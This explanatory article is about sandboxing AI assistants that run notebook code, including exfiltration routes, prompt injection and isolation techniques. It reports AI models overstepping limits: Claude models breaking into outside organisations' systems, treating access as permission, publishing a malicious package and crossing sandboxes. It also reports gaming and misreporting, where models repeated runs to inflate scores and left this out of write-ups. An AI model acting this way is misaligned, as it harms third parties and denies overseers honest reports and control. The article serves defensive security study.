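*The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that the San Diego Supercomputer Center has run since 2020. Researchers there were starting notebooks from the command line with the default settings, which sent everything unencrypted, including the notebook's address and password, so anyone able to watch the traffic could steal both. The centre's policy calls a notebook a "backdoor" into the user's account.

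Two standard remedies had already failed in practice. The first was for users to create their own encryption certificates, but browsers don't trust these, and an impostor could present one too. The second was to send the traffic through an encrypted tunnel, which was secure but fiddly, and some networks dropped idle connections after a minute or two. Thomas and colleagues found that users went back to "the easy insecure thing they've always done" when the secure way took effort.

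The centre therefore made the secure method easy to use. A user runs one script, which starts the notebook and prints an encrypted web address unique to that notebook. The separate addresses also stop one person's notebook from picking up another's login cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. Thomas and colleagues report no break-ins before or after the change, so their account is evidence about how researchers behave, not about how often they are attacked. The service protects only access to the notebook and does not protect against a hostile file that the user opens in it.

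### A shared notebook that asks for the whole Drive

An attack can succeed without a flaw to exploit, as in one case in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, where everything worked as designed. PromptRiskDB's *Arbitrary Code Execution with Google Colab* reproduces the case and lists it as an exercise, so there was no real victim.

A user finds a notebook on a public website, or is sent one, and opens it in Colab. The notebook asks to connect to the user's Google Drive, which is a normal request, since people often keep training data or save results there. Colab warns that code in the notebook will be able to modify the user's files, and advises reading the code first. If the user accepts, the code can create, change and delete every file in the Drive, and view the user's photos and contacts. In the exercise, the notebook searched the Drive for machine-learning models and then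 opened remote access.

The warning was accurate, but few users could act on it. An author can disguise harmful code or put it in another file that the notebook downloads later, leaving nothing in the notebook that looks suspicious. The permission was also far broader than the task required, because a researcher who needs one table from her Drive has to grant access to everything in it.

### What opening a notebook should be allowed to do

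Most people open a file to see what is in it. Software that opens a file should therefore only read and display it, without starting programs, installing packages, or sending requests that carry the user's credentials.

marimo now comes close to this. According to its configuration guide, it ignores any notebook setting that concerns AI, MCP, code completion, stored secrets or the server, along with the one that would run cells automatically on opening. Even displaying text takes care. Until the user runs something, marimo strips scripts from whatever it shows, and in October 2025 it had to fix a flaw in molab, its hosted service, that let crafted text run code in the surrounding page.

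Because of these limits, a laboratory can't give students a notebook that already points to its own AI server and tools. Each student has to enter those settings separately, or the laboratory has to put them in a project file. marimo still obeys most settings in project files, and its security page warns users to open notebooks only from projects they trust. A researcher who downloads a whole project folder therefore gets less protection than one who downloads a single notebook.

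An allowlist seems worth the inconvenience. A filter that removes known dangerous settings has to work perfectly and be updated for each new feature. AI features have been arriving quickly, and marimo's filter failed on two of them. With an allowlist, a setting that nobody has considered has no effect, so the worst result of an oversight is that a user has to type in an address.

Package requirements are harder to handle safely, because installing a Python package can run its author's code. If marimo ignored the requirements, the block would lose its main purpose. marimo's "sandbox" command doesn't solve this, because it gives a notebook its own set of packages but does not limit which files the code can reach. A separate option for untrusted notebooks opens a temporary copy inside a container, which is better protection against a file from a stranger. But the researcher has to suspect the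 file, install container software, and save her edits before closing.

An assistant makes it harder for a researcher to open a notebook without running it. If she asks the assistant to explain a colleague's notebook, it may run a few cells to see what they produce. marimo's protections last only until the first cell runs, after which it treats the notebook's output as trusted. If marimo counts the assistant's run as the researcher's own, it will trust the output of a file that she never decided to trust.

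## Harm the model does without an attacker

An assistant can cause harm even if no file is malicious, all the software is up to date and nobody is trying to steal anything. It can report a wrong result from a program that ran without an error, destroy data by mistake, or overreach by using files, credentials or systems that the task did not call for. How much a sandbox helps depends on the kind of harm and on what the researcher has put inside it.

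| What the assistant does | Hosted container with uploaded copies | Sandbox on the researcher's laptop that includes her project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a wrong readmission rate | She receives the wrong rate | She receives the wrong rate |
| Overwrites the patient table | The original survives on her laptop | The original is gone unless she has a backup |
| Opens the older table with patients' names | Only if she uploaded it | Possible if the table is in the folder or still in the kernel's memory |
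| Queries the hospital's database | Only if she uploaded the key and the container allows the connection | Possible if the sandbox passes on the key and allows the connection |

### Wrong results from programs that run

If the assistant writes code that solves the wrong problem, the program still finishes normally and prints a number. It produces no error message like the one that lets the assistant correct a misspelled column name.

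Suppose 1,000 patients received each treatment, and 100 on the first and 20 on the second died at home before they could return to hospital. In each group, a fifth of the survivors returned. If the assistant divides the number who returned by all 1,000 patients, it gets 18.0% for the first treatment and 19.6% for the second, so the treatment with five times as many deaths looks slightly better. No sandbox would stop this, because the program opens only the file it should and gives the researcher the figure she asked for.

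Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, measured errors of this sort in another field. Their benchmark contains 2,000 plain-English requests about electricity grids, such as disconnecting a line and reporting the lowest voltage. The model writes a Python program using pandapower, a library for grid calculations, and the testers compare its answer with that of a trusted reference program. Among the larger downloadable models, only about half of the first attempts that ran to the end gave the right answer, so a run without errors was weak evidence of a correct result.

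Programs that returned the correct number did not always perform the requested analysis. Wu and colleagues worked with two practising power engineers to audit 610 programs whose answers had matched the reference, and they estimate that 18.5% of such programs had not done what was asked. Some used the wrong grid, skipped a change that the request specified, or read the answer from the wrong column. These programs could still pass because the test accepted answers within about 1% of the reference. For example, disconnecting one line may barely change the lowest voltage, so a program that skipped this step could still give an accepted answer. Wu and colleagues warn that such a program can silently analyse the wrong network or operating point and lead to a bad operating decision.

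Suppose a codebook says to leave out a clinic that changed its forms, but a program includes it. The resulting rate could be almost right this year and pass a colleague's check, then be badly wrong next year when the clinic has more patients.

The cycle of writing, running and reading code tends to remove visible errors and leave silent ones. When Wu and colleagues gave models up to three chances to repair their programs from error messages, the share of programs that ran rose faster than the share that were correct. They also compared 170 pairs of programs in which two methods had both produced a matching number. The share that had followed the wrong analysis was 34.1% when models received only error messages, and 12.4% when they also received selected documentation and a notice if their number was wrong. Good documentation therefore seems to protect against silent errors, but a codebook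 is also a route for prompt injection.

Automatic checks caught about nine in ten of the wrong analyses, but fewer than half of the programs they flagged had a real error. The checks are accurate enough for deciding which programs an expert should read first.

This test used mid-priced or downloadable models from early 2026, which worked without tools in a specialised library. Current models probably make fewer mistakes with an ordinary table of patients. But Wu and colleagues could check every result against a trusted answer, which a researcher asking her own question doesn't have.

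The assistant's own summary may not reveal the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a better method for training language models. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours in a sandbox without internet access. The benchmark was a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

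Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that some would score well by chance. Their logs show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly and for only some measures, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The sandbox kept the models off the internet but did not prevent any of this.

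In a readmission study, an assistant could similarly count returns within 7, 30 or 90 days, then split the patients by age, sex or ward. If the treatments don't differ, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold. A summary that reported only that comparison could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead the researcher. The models in Epoch's test had a score to beat, which encouraged them to search for a favorable result. Asking an assistant whether the rates differ encourages this less than asking it to find a difference.

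A model that programs well may still choose the wrong measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. In a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes open-ended research from tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents are now making progress. Verifying that 30-day readmission is a fair way to compare two treatments is much harder than verifying that a program runs.

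### Data lost by mistake

To clean a table, an assistant usually loads it into the kernel, changes the copy in memory and saves the result. If it uses the original file name, it overwrites the original data. The researcher has the clean table she asked for, so she may not notice until she needs rows that the assistant dropped. The kernel may still hold the original data in a variable from an earlier cell, but only until it restarts.

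A sandbox can't distinguish this save from a legitimate one, because the task requires the program to write to that folder. It helps only if the sole copy is somewhere else. A hosted service arranges this as a side effect of uploading. On a laptop, the researcher would have to give the assistant a duplicate or make the original read-only. (Sandboxes can also stop a faulty program from using up the machine's memory, and some products ask for approval before a deletion.)

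Mistakes in a shared system are harder to contain. Deleting the container does not undo a careless update to the hospital's own records.

Wu and colleagues built software to run their models' programs with some simple protections against accidents. It redirected programs' output files to a separate working folder, removed commands that would have shut down Python, and stopped programs that ran too long. These measures would prevent many accidents but few deliberate attacks. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the measures are not a security boundary, because the software did not block the network or restrict which files a program could open.

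A model's mistake can also lead it to do more serious harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes a security exercise from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a test machine. The model accidentally gave the test machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which disconnected it and made the exercise impossible. The model recognised the problem and tried to end the task, but a configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times, but also kept looking for another way to finish. It eventually broke into an outside organisation's computer and read one person's personal information.

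### Overreach

The researcher's assistant could face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose her table has no dates for patients who returned to a different hospital. A good assistant would report that it can't answer the question for those patients, but one that keeps trying may use the database key to look for the dates.

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems. In each, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard security test in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden text. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

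The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 most resembles the hospital example. After failing to find the text on its assigned target, the model discovered a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its written reasoning, the model described the company's website as real, but it assumed the site was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the names matched. It downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account.

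Anthropic later replayed the run and stopped it at various points to ask questions. Opus 4.7 answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. It had treated access as permission, and a model could make the same mistake with a database key in an environment variable.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them exposed its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone.

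Throughout the run, Mythos 5's reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the run, and those copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of it that way.

In the remaining incident, the test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine on schedule. The model searched for the machine, concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into a third party's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Stopping may have been luck, because the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays.

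Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish the task. The company found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained one version of the model on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was blocked, and another without those exercises but with penalties for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable. It now considers dropping the exercises a mistake.

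That trade-off matters for data analysis too. An assistant that rarely interrupts is more pleasant to use, but the researcher needs it to ask questions such as "The return dates are missing; should I stop here?"

Some of the replays suggest simple precautions. When Anthropic added a message listing what was in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. A rule that the researcher gives at the start of a long session may therefore become less effective as the assistant works. A forceful note that access was prohibited stopped Opus 4.7 entirely. When the instructions let the research model end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so if its target had only recently disappeared, but it was less likely to after a long search for alternatives. These replays began in the middle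 of a hacking exercise, so they may not predict what happens in a notebook. Even so, it takes little effort to tell an assistant which data it may use and that "the table doesn't contain this" is an acceptable answer.

Instructions are no substitute for isolation. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Everyone involved had assumed they were.

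### How far the tests apply to data analysis

A model told to hack a company is in a very different position from one asked to compare two treatments. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents also seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, mostly from testing and training, and found no other case as severe.

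Anthropic's follow-up tests are less reassuring because they included ordinary technical work, with simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering, machine learning and system administration. None of the tasks could be completed without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

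Most data analysis can be done within the rules, so these percentages would greatly overstate the risk in an average session. They are more relevant when the data cannot answer the question, which researchers often discover only after the assistant has started work.

Newer models did better in another of Anthropic's tests, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

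| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

A test in a weakened sandbox measures whether a model will use an available way out, not whether it can break out of a secure sandbox. The large drop from 39% to 3.1% should be good news for users of Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

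The test also counts only what a model takes from outside the sandbox. On the researcher's laptop, the database key and the older table with patients' names are inside the space the model was given, so a model with a low score might still use them.

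## Sandbox isolation and what it can contain

Engineers use the word "sandbox" for anything from a few restrictions on one program to a complete computer simulated in software. Two notebooks that both run code in a sandbox may therefore protect a researcher very differently. Four questions help to compare them:

- Can the code read, change or take over the host, meaning the machine on which the sandbox runs?
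- Can it reach other users' data on that machine, or use up their share of its memory and processor time?
- Can it leave something behind that affects the researcher's later sessions?
- Which network addresses can it connect to?

A sandbox can contain one kind of threat and miss another. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Geiger (2026) argues that no single technology covers every threat from coding agents, because an agent that runs commands, changes files and uses the network has "the same capability profile as a compromised workload". In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, Geiger (2026) describes two products with opposite gaps. NVIDIA's OpenShell catches attempts to send data out but can't stop an attack on the operating-system kernel. Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers confine such an attack but don't filter network traffic. Geiger was writing for Red Hat, which sells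 the second product, but both gaps are real.

Who benefits from protecting the host depends on where the code runs. On a researcher's laptop, code that escapes the sandbox exposes her email, saved passwords and other projects. In a hosted service, the host belongs to the provider, and strong isolation protects the provider from its customers' code and the customers, including the researcher, from each other's.

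### A working directory is not a boundary

Every running program has a working directory, the folder where it looks for a file when the code gives only the file's name. If the hospital researcher keeps her notebook in a folder for the readmission study, code that opens the patient table by name gets the one in that folder. This keeps projects tidy but doesn't restrict access, because code can also give a file's full location and open anything her account can open. The separate output folder that Wu and colleagues gave their models' programs worked the same way.

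Checks in the application around the model have a similar weakness. The application can inspect a program before running it, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application cannot monitor what happens once that program starts another one. Operating system restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

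### Five ways to isolate code

To read a disk or send a message over a network, a Python program must make a request, called a system call, to the operating-system kernel. The main isolation techniques differ in what they put between these calls and the host.

The lightest sandbox is a restricted process, an ordinary program from which the operating system refuses certain requests. Linux has a feature for this called Landlock, and macOS has Seatbelt. The researcher could allow the notebook's code to open the study folder and nothing else, and any attempt to open her email would fail. The code starts almost at once and can use the software already on her laptop. But it still runs on the host's kernel, which on Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any part the code can call may let it escape. Writing the rules also takes care, because Python packages often save temporary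 files in unexpected places and fail if they can't.

A container has its own file system, list of running programs and network connections. Code inside it can't reach the researcher's other projects unless someone connects a folder from the host. The operator can also cap the container's memory and processor time. Most Python packages work unchanged. Pillar Security, an AI security company, puts the start-up time of one container service, Daytona, at about 90 milliseconds. However, a container still uses the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can give the code control of the host and every other container on it.

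gVisor, an open-source program from Google, reduces that exposure by intercepting system calls. It acts as a second operating-system kernel between the container and the host's own. When the code asks to open a file, gVisor handles the request and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. An attacker therefore has far less of the host's operating-system kernel to work on, though a flaw in gVisor itself could be serious. The detour slows each system call. A long calculation hardly suffers, because it makes few of them, while a program that opens thousands of small files can slow down noticeably. Some unusual software also needs system calls that gVisor doesn't support.

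Pillar Security reports that Modal, a cloud computing company, runs more than 20,000 containers with gVisor. Administrators who use Google Cloud's Agent Sandbox service can keep a pool of gVisor sandboxes ready, so a new task can begin in under a second.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own operating-system kernel. The processor's hardware keeps its memory apart from the host's, and a program called a hypervisor manages the connection between them. Code that exploits a flaw in the microVM's kernel takes over only the microVM. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware. NVIDIA recommends this kind of isolation and considers gVisor's guarantees different and potentially weaker.

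The main drawback of microVMs is their memory use, because each one carries its own guest operating system, according to an IT Brief New Zealand report on the cost of running agents. The delay they add is too short to notice when a person is already waiting several seconds for a language model. Pillar Security puts it at about 150 milliseconds for E2B, a service that runs microVMs.

Large providers now seem willing to accept the tradeoff. In October 2026, *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) introduced a Google system meant for hundreds of millions of agents. According to *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (EconoTimes, 2026), the system already runs Google's Gemini work agent and can suspend an idle microVM and restore it later, so that a waiting agent doesn't tie up a processor. The work agent is a separate product from Gemini Notebook,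 so its use of the system doesn't establish how Gemini Notebook runs code.

With WebAssembly, the code runs in the user's browser, as it did in ChatGPT's Canvas when Park examined it. The program gets a block of memory and can call only the functions that the web page provides. It can't open files on the laptop unless the user hands them to the page. Since nothing runs on the provider's machines, other customers are safe from it. The code shares the browser with the page, so its safety depends on the browser and on how much the page can do. The code can send web requests within the browser's rules, but it can't normally connect directly to the hospital's database.

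Many scientific Python packages contain parts written in faster languages, and someone has to rebuild those parts before they work in WebAssembly. Calculations also run more slowly than they would outside the browser, and a large table may not fit in the memory the browser allows.

None of these techniques determines whether code can reach the network or whether anything carries over to later sessions. An operator can give a microVM full internet access and keep it running for a month, or cut an ordinary container off from the network and delete it after an hour. If the researcher's main worry is leaking patient records, the container may be safer. The route out in the Claude security exercises was also an open network connection.

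### What hosted services promise

Most users of a hosted notebook can't choose or inspect the isolation technique, so they depend on the provider's published terms. The table compares five Google services. "Not stated" means Google's announcements and help pages for the product don't cover the point.

| Service | Isolation | Network access for code | Installing packages | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
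| Gemini Notebook | A "secure cloud computer" for each notebook | Not stated | Not stated | Uploaded sources, until the user deletes them; not stated for the code's environment |
| Code Execution, for developers of agents | Separate from the host and from other sandboxes | None | Not allowed | The sandbox's memory, for up to 14 days |
| Cloud Run sandboxes, for developers of agents | A read-only view of the developer's container, without its environment variables | None, unless the developer turns it on | The code uses packages already in the container | Nothing, unless the developer exports it |
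| Colab | Google's machines, with access to notebooks managed through Drive sharing | Always available | Users can install their own | Notebooks, in Google Drive |
| Colab Enterprise | A machine that Google Cloud starts for the user | Depends on the organisation's settings | Depends on the machine and its network settings | The machine, until it shuts down for inactivity |

Gemini Notebook, the product most likely to attract people without a technical background, has the least detailed terms. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat and Woodward both announced a "secure cloud computer" without explaining what makes it secure.

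According to one secondary report, Google makes a stronger promise, that the environment has no outbound internet connection and no access to files outside the notebook. This may well be true, since Google's sandboxes for developers have no network access by default. But the promise is not in either announcement, Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook* or its guide for administrators. A hospital that wants to rely on it should get it from Google in writing. Even then, the promise would cover only the environment where the code runs, and the assistant can also search the web.

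Google's terms for stored data are clearer. On work and school accounts, Google doesn't keep Gemini Notebook's prompts and responses after a session ends, but uploaded files remain until the user deletes them. Neither rule makes clear whether a cleaned copy of the patient table, written by a program during the session, is kept. Google also warns administrators that data-region settings don't apply to data that Gemini Notebook processes and caches. A hospital that must keep its records in one country can't rely on those settings, however good the sandbox is.

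Documentation for developers who build their own assistants is more precise. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a sandbox with a limited file system and no network access, which accepts up to 100 MB of files per request. The sandbox includes many Python libraries, such as pandas for tables and statsmodels for statistics. It also includes several libraries for sending web requests, but they can't reach the internet. It doesn't include lifelines, a popular package for survival analysis, and researchers can't install it. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* adds that one agent's actions in a sandbox don't affect other agents or users on the same system.

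Keeping the sandbox's memory for up to 14 days saves an assistant from reloading the table for every question, but it also lets mistakes affect later work. If a program on Monday removes patients over 80 from the table in memory, a program on Thursday may calculate a readmission rate without them. A developer can set a shorter lifetime or start a new sandbox for each piece of work.

The Gemini API, which gives programmers direct access to Google's models, has a simpler code-execution tool. In Google's sample code, the API returns the code the model wrote and the result of running it as separate steps, so an application can record exactly what ran.

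Cloud Run, Google Cloud's service for running containers, discards everything when a sandbox ends. Code in the sandbox can read the developer's container, but any changes it makes go to a temporary layer in memory. An accident or attack in one session should therefore leave nothing behind for the next, unless the developer exports a file and loads it again. ChatGPT's interpreter also reset after each session when Park examined it in 2024. Code in a Cloud Run sandbox also can't contact the metadata server, an internal address from which programs on a cloud machine can obtain credentials.

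Ordinary Colab has "the internet always available", according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Colab Enterprise*. Researchers can therefore install any public package or download a dataset, but a hostile program can also use the connection to send data out. In Colab Enterprise, the organisation can apply Google Cloud's network controls.

Colab Enterprise puts sensitive data at risk in a different way, because by default a notebook's code runs with the user's own credentials and has the same access to Google Cloud as the user. Even if that code cannot reach the host, it could read every cloud database that the user is allowed to read. The machine shuts down after a period of inactivity, but Google Cloud presents this as a way to control costs, and users can turn it off.

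### Code that uses up the machine

Even a program that reads only the data it is allowed to read can run forever or fill the memory or disk. This may happen through an attack or by accident, as when a badly written join between two patient tables produces billions of rows. Without limits, such a program could slow down or crash other people's work on the same machine. A memory limit usually confines the crash to the researcher's own kernel, though she loses any results she hasn't saved.

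Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, made an early attempt to measure how commercial models handle requests of this kind. Chua, who works at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested seven models from OpenAI and Google in their makers' own code interpreters. The test had 1,260 prompts about processor time, memory and disk space. Sixty asked plainly for a heavy task, such as repeating a calculation for a minute or two. The other 1,200 combined 60 further tasks with 20 cover stories, such as a claim that the user was tuning a computer system. Another model, GPT-4.1, then sorted the results into six categories. Three of them appear below:

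| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the remaining cases, the model asked a question, suggested something safer or wrote code that didn't do the job.

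Chua regards the low refusal rates as a serious vulnerability. That reading is too strong, because the prompts stayed within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, which Chua gives as one to two gigabytes of memory and no network connection. A model that completes such a task has done what the user asked with the resources the provider allowed. Many of the timeouts may show the sandbox working properly. Google stopped code after 30 seconds, so a Gemini model could not finish a 90-second task. (Chua's own limit for a test was either five minutes or three, as the paper gives both.)

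The paper also concludes that cover stories weaken the models' defences. In its overall comparison, 29.3% of requests with cover stories timed out, compared with 6.7% of plain ones. But those figures match the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. That model refused none of the plain requests and mostly answered them with code that didn't work, so it had little defence for a cover story to weaken.

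The test showed that models in 2025 rarely declined heavy work, so any protection had to come from limits in the sandbox. Chua did not measure whether one user's program slowed another's, which a hospital sharing a server would most need to know. All seven models are now old and their successors may behave differently, but a limit on memory or running time works the same way whichever model writes the code.

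### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's guidance comes from its AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. The team bases its advice on experience and gives no test results. It considers three controls mandatory for coding agents exposed to indirect prompt injection:

1. Block network connections except to approved destinations. This makes it much harder for a hostile program to send data out or to let an attacker control the machine remotely.
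2. Block writing to files outside the workspace, the folder that holds the current project. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, for instance when the user opens a terminal, so a change to one can take effect long after the agent has finished.
3. Block writing to configuration files everywhere, including inside the workspace. These files can contain commands that other software runs outside the sandbox.

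The last of these controls is needed because isolation alone does not protect files shared with the host. An assistant and its user normally share the project folder, so programs outside the sandbox can also read files that the code writes inside it. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported on 2026 research that found escapes in which trusted software on the host acted on such files. In a marimo project, the settings file needs this protection. NVIDIA advises letting only the user edit settings files, by hand, and blocking changes by the agent even if the user approves them.

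NVIDIA recommends several other measures but does not make them mandatory. One is to put the whole code editor in the sandbox, since many products isolate only the commands the agent runs and leave its other tools outside. Another is to destroy and rebuild long-lived sandboxes on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because they collect old credentials, code and data. A sandbox a researcher reuses for a year could hold extracts from several studies, and one bad program could read them all.

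The guidance also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't require it. This makes some sense for programmers if the network block holds, since code that reads a secret then has few ways to send it anywhere. It suits a hospital less well. If the older table with patients' names is in a neighbouring folder, a program could read it and print the names in a chart that the researcher later shows to colleagues. People with no right to see the names would then see them, even though nobody had stolen anything. For patient data, the limit on reading should be mandatory too.

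NVIDIA's guidance would let an agent read and change ordinary workspace files without asking. An assistant that follows all three mandatory controls can therefore still overwrite the only copy of the patient table. The guidance leaves the user responsible for errors in the agent's output.

### The patient table inside a perfect sandbox

Even a perfect sandbox has to let in the data that the code will analyse. Suppose the researcher's code runs in a flawless microVM with no network connection. No other customer shares the hardware, and the provider deletes everything when she finishes. She uploads the patient table and the codebook and asks for the two readmission rates.

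The program has to read the table to calculate the rates, so it can read all fifty thousand rows and every column. If the codebook contains the false note about patients over 80, the program can still remove those patients. If the table includes names, the program can print them, and its output goes to the model and may appear in the answer on her screen. Each of these actions uses only the file she supplied.

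Deleting the microVM afterwards protects her next session, but may also destroy the altered table, which would have shown her that the older patients were missing. She could still find the error if the service had kept a record of the code, or if she compared the patient count in the answer with the count in her original file. If she had removed the column of names before uploading the table, no program in the sandbox could have printed them.

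## How data leaves a sandbox

A program in a flawless microVM with no network connection can't send out a table of patient records. Few sandboxes are this isolated, because programs need to download packages, query databases and read web pages. A hostile program can use the connections opened for these purposes to send data out.

### Three conditions for theft

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a simple argument about when prompt injection can lead to theft. It starts from the premise that a model follows instructions in the material it reads and can't reliably tell who wrote them. Theft then requires three conditions:

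- **Private data:** the assistant can read something worth stealing, such as the patient table.
- **Untrusted content:** the assistant reads text that an attacker could have written, such as the codebook.
- **Outward communication:** the assistant, or code that it runs, can send information to a place where the attacker can collect it.

An attacker can steal data by planting instructions only if the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate outside the sandbox. Removing any one of these conditions blocks the theft, even if the model obeys every planted instruction. This is more useful than a promise that a model or filter resists most attacks. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, which is reasonable because an attacker can keep trying.

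Willison also claims that an attacker can "easily" steal data from a system that meets all three conditions. Newer models have made this harder, although Anthropic's tests with Shade suggest that a practised attacker can still succeed.

Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this weakness since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and NotebookLM. The vendors fixed it promptly in almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. The hospital researcher would probably close that route too, since she needs both the table and the codebook for her study.

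GitLab, which hosts software projects, applies this test to its own AI agents. Its *Security threats in agentic systems* rates one mode of running them as safer because the sandbox and the limits on tools remove at least one of the three conditions. In the other modes, all three are present unless the customer strictly restricts the tools, and safety depends mainly on human approval.

A user can restore a missing condition by adding a tool. Willison blames MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources, and cites a GitHub MCP server that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public posts that anyone might have written, open private projects, and publish their contents.

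### Cases that test the argument

Suppose a researcher's code has no network connection, and a sentence in the codebook leads the assistant to put patients' names in a hidden sheet of the results spreadsheet. When she emails the spreadsheet to her collaborator, as agreed, she sends the names out of the sandbox with it. The argument that a leak requires outward communication still holds if that includes communication through people, but then cutting off the network doesn't fully remove the condition. The risk is greater than it may seem, because the people who can edit a shared codebook often receive the results.

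Two assistants can also meet the conditions between them. Suppose one has the patient table but no outward connection, and the other has a connection but no private data. If they share a folder, the first can leave patient records there for the second to send. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, tested an attack of this kind on a research computer and found that a monitor had to compare the two agents' behaviour to detect it. A hospital therefore has to apply Willison's test to everything that shares files, taken as a group.

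Some prompt injections, such as the false note about patients over 80, do harm without sending any data out, so blocking network access doesn't protect against all of them. Willison is writing about data theft and doesn't claim to cover these cases.

### Six routes out

Each outward route is open because the assistant or its user needs it for something.

| Route | Why it is open | How data can leave |
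|---|---|---|
| Direct web access | Programs download datasets and read web pages | A program sends data to the attacker's address |
| Name lookups | Programs have to turn a site's name into a network address | The name in the request contains the data |
| Package sites | Analyses need libraries that the sandbox lacks | A program takes over the package server and uses its connection |
| Approved services that accept uploads | Users store code or results there | A program uploads data to the attacker's account on the same service |
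| The connection to the model provider | The model needs each program's output | The data travels in requests to the model |
| Output shown to the user | The user needs an answer | The user passes on a file that contains the data, or the chat display loads a link or image that does |

Direct web access is the simplest route, and some products allow it. Vercel, a cloud company, gives its sandboxes unrestricted internet access unless the customer changes the setting. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. In it, hidden text in an online guide led the assistant to collect credentials and code from the user's project, then send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser. An allowlist of approved sites would block the simple version of this attack but is less effective against the other routes.

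### Name lookups in Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a code interpreter for AI agents as part of Bedrock AgentCore. It runs each session in a microVM. AWS originally described the interpreter's "sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but programs in it could still look up the names of public websites.

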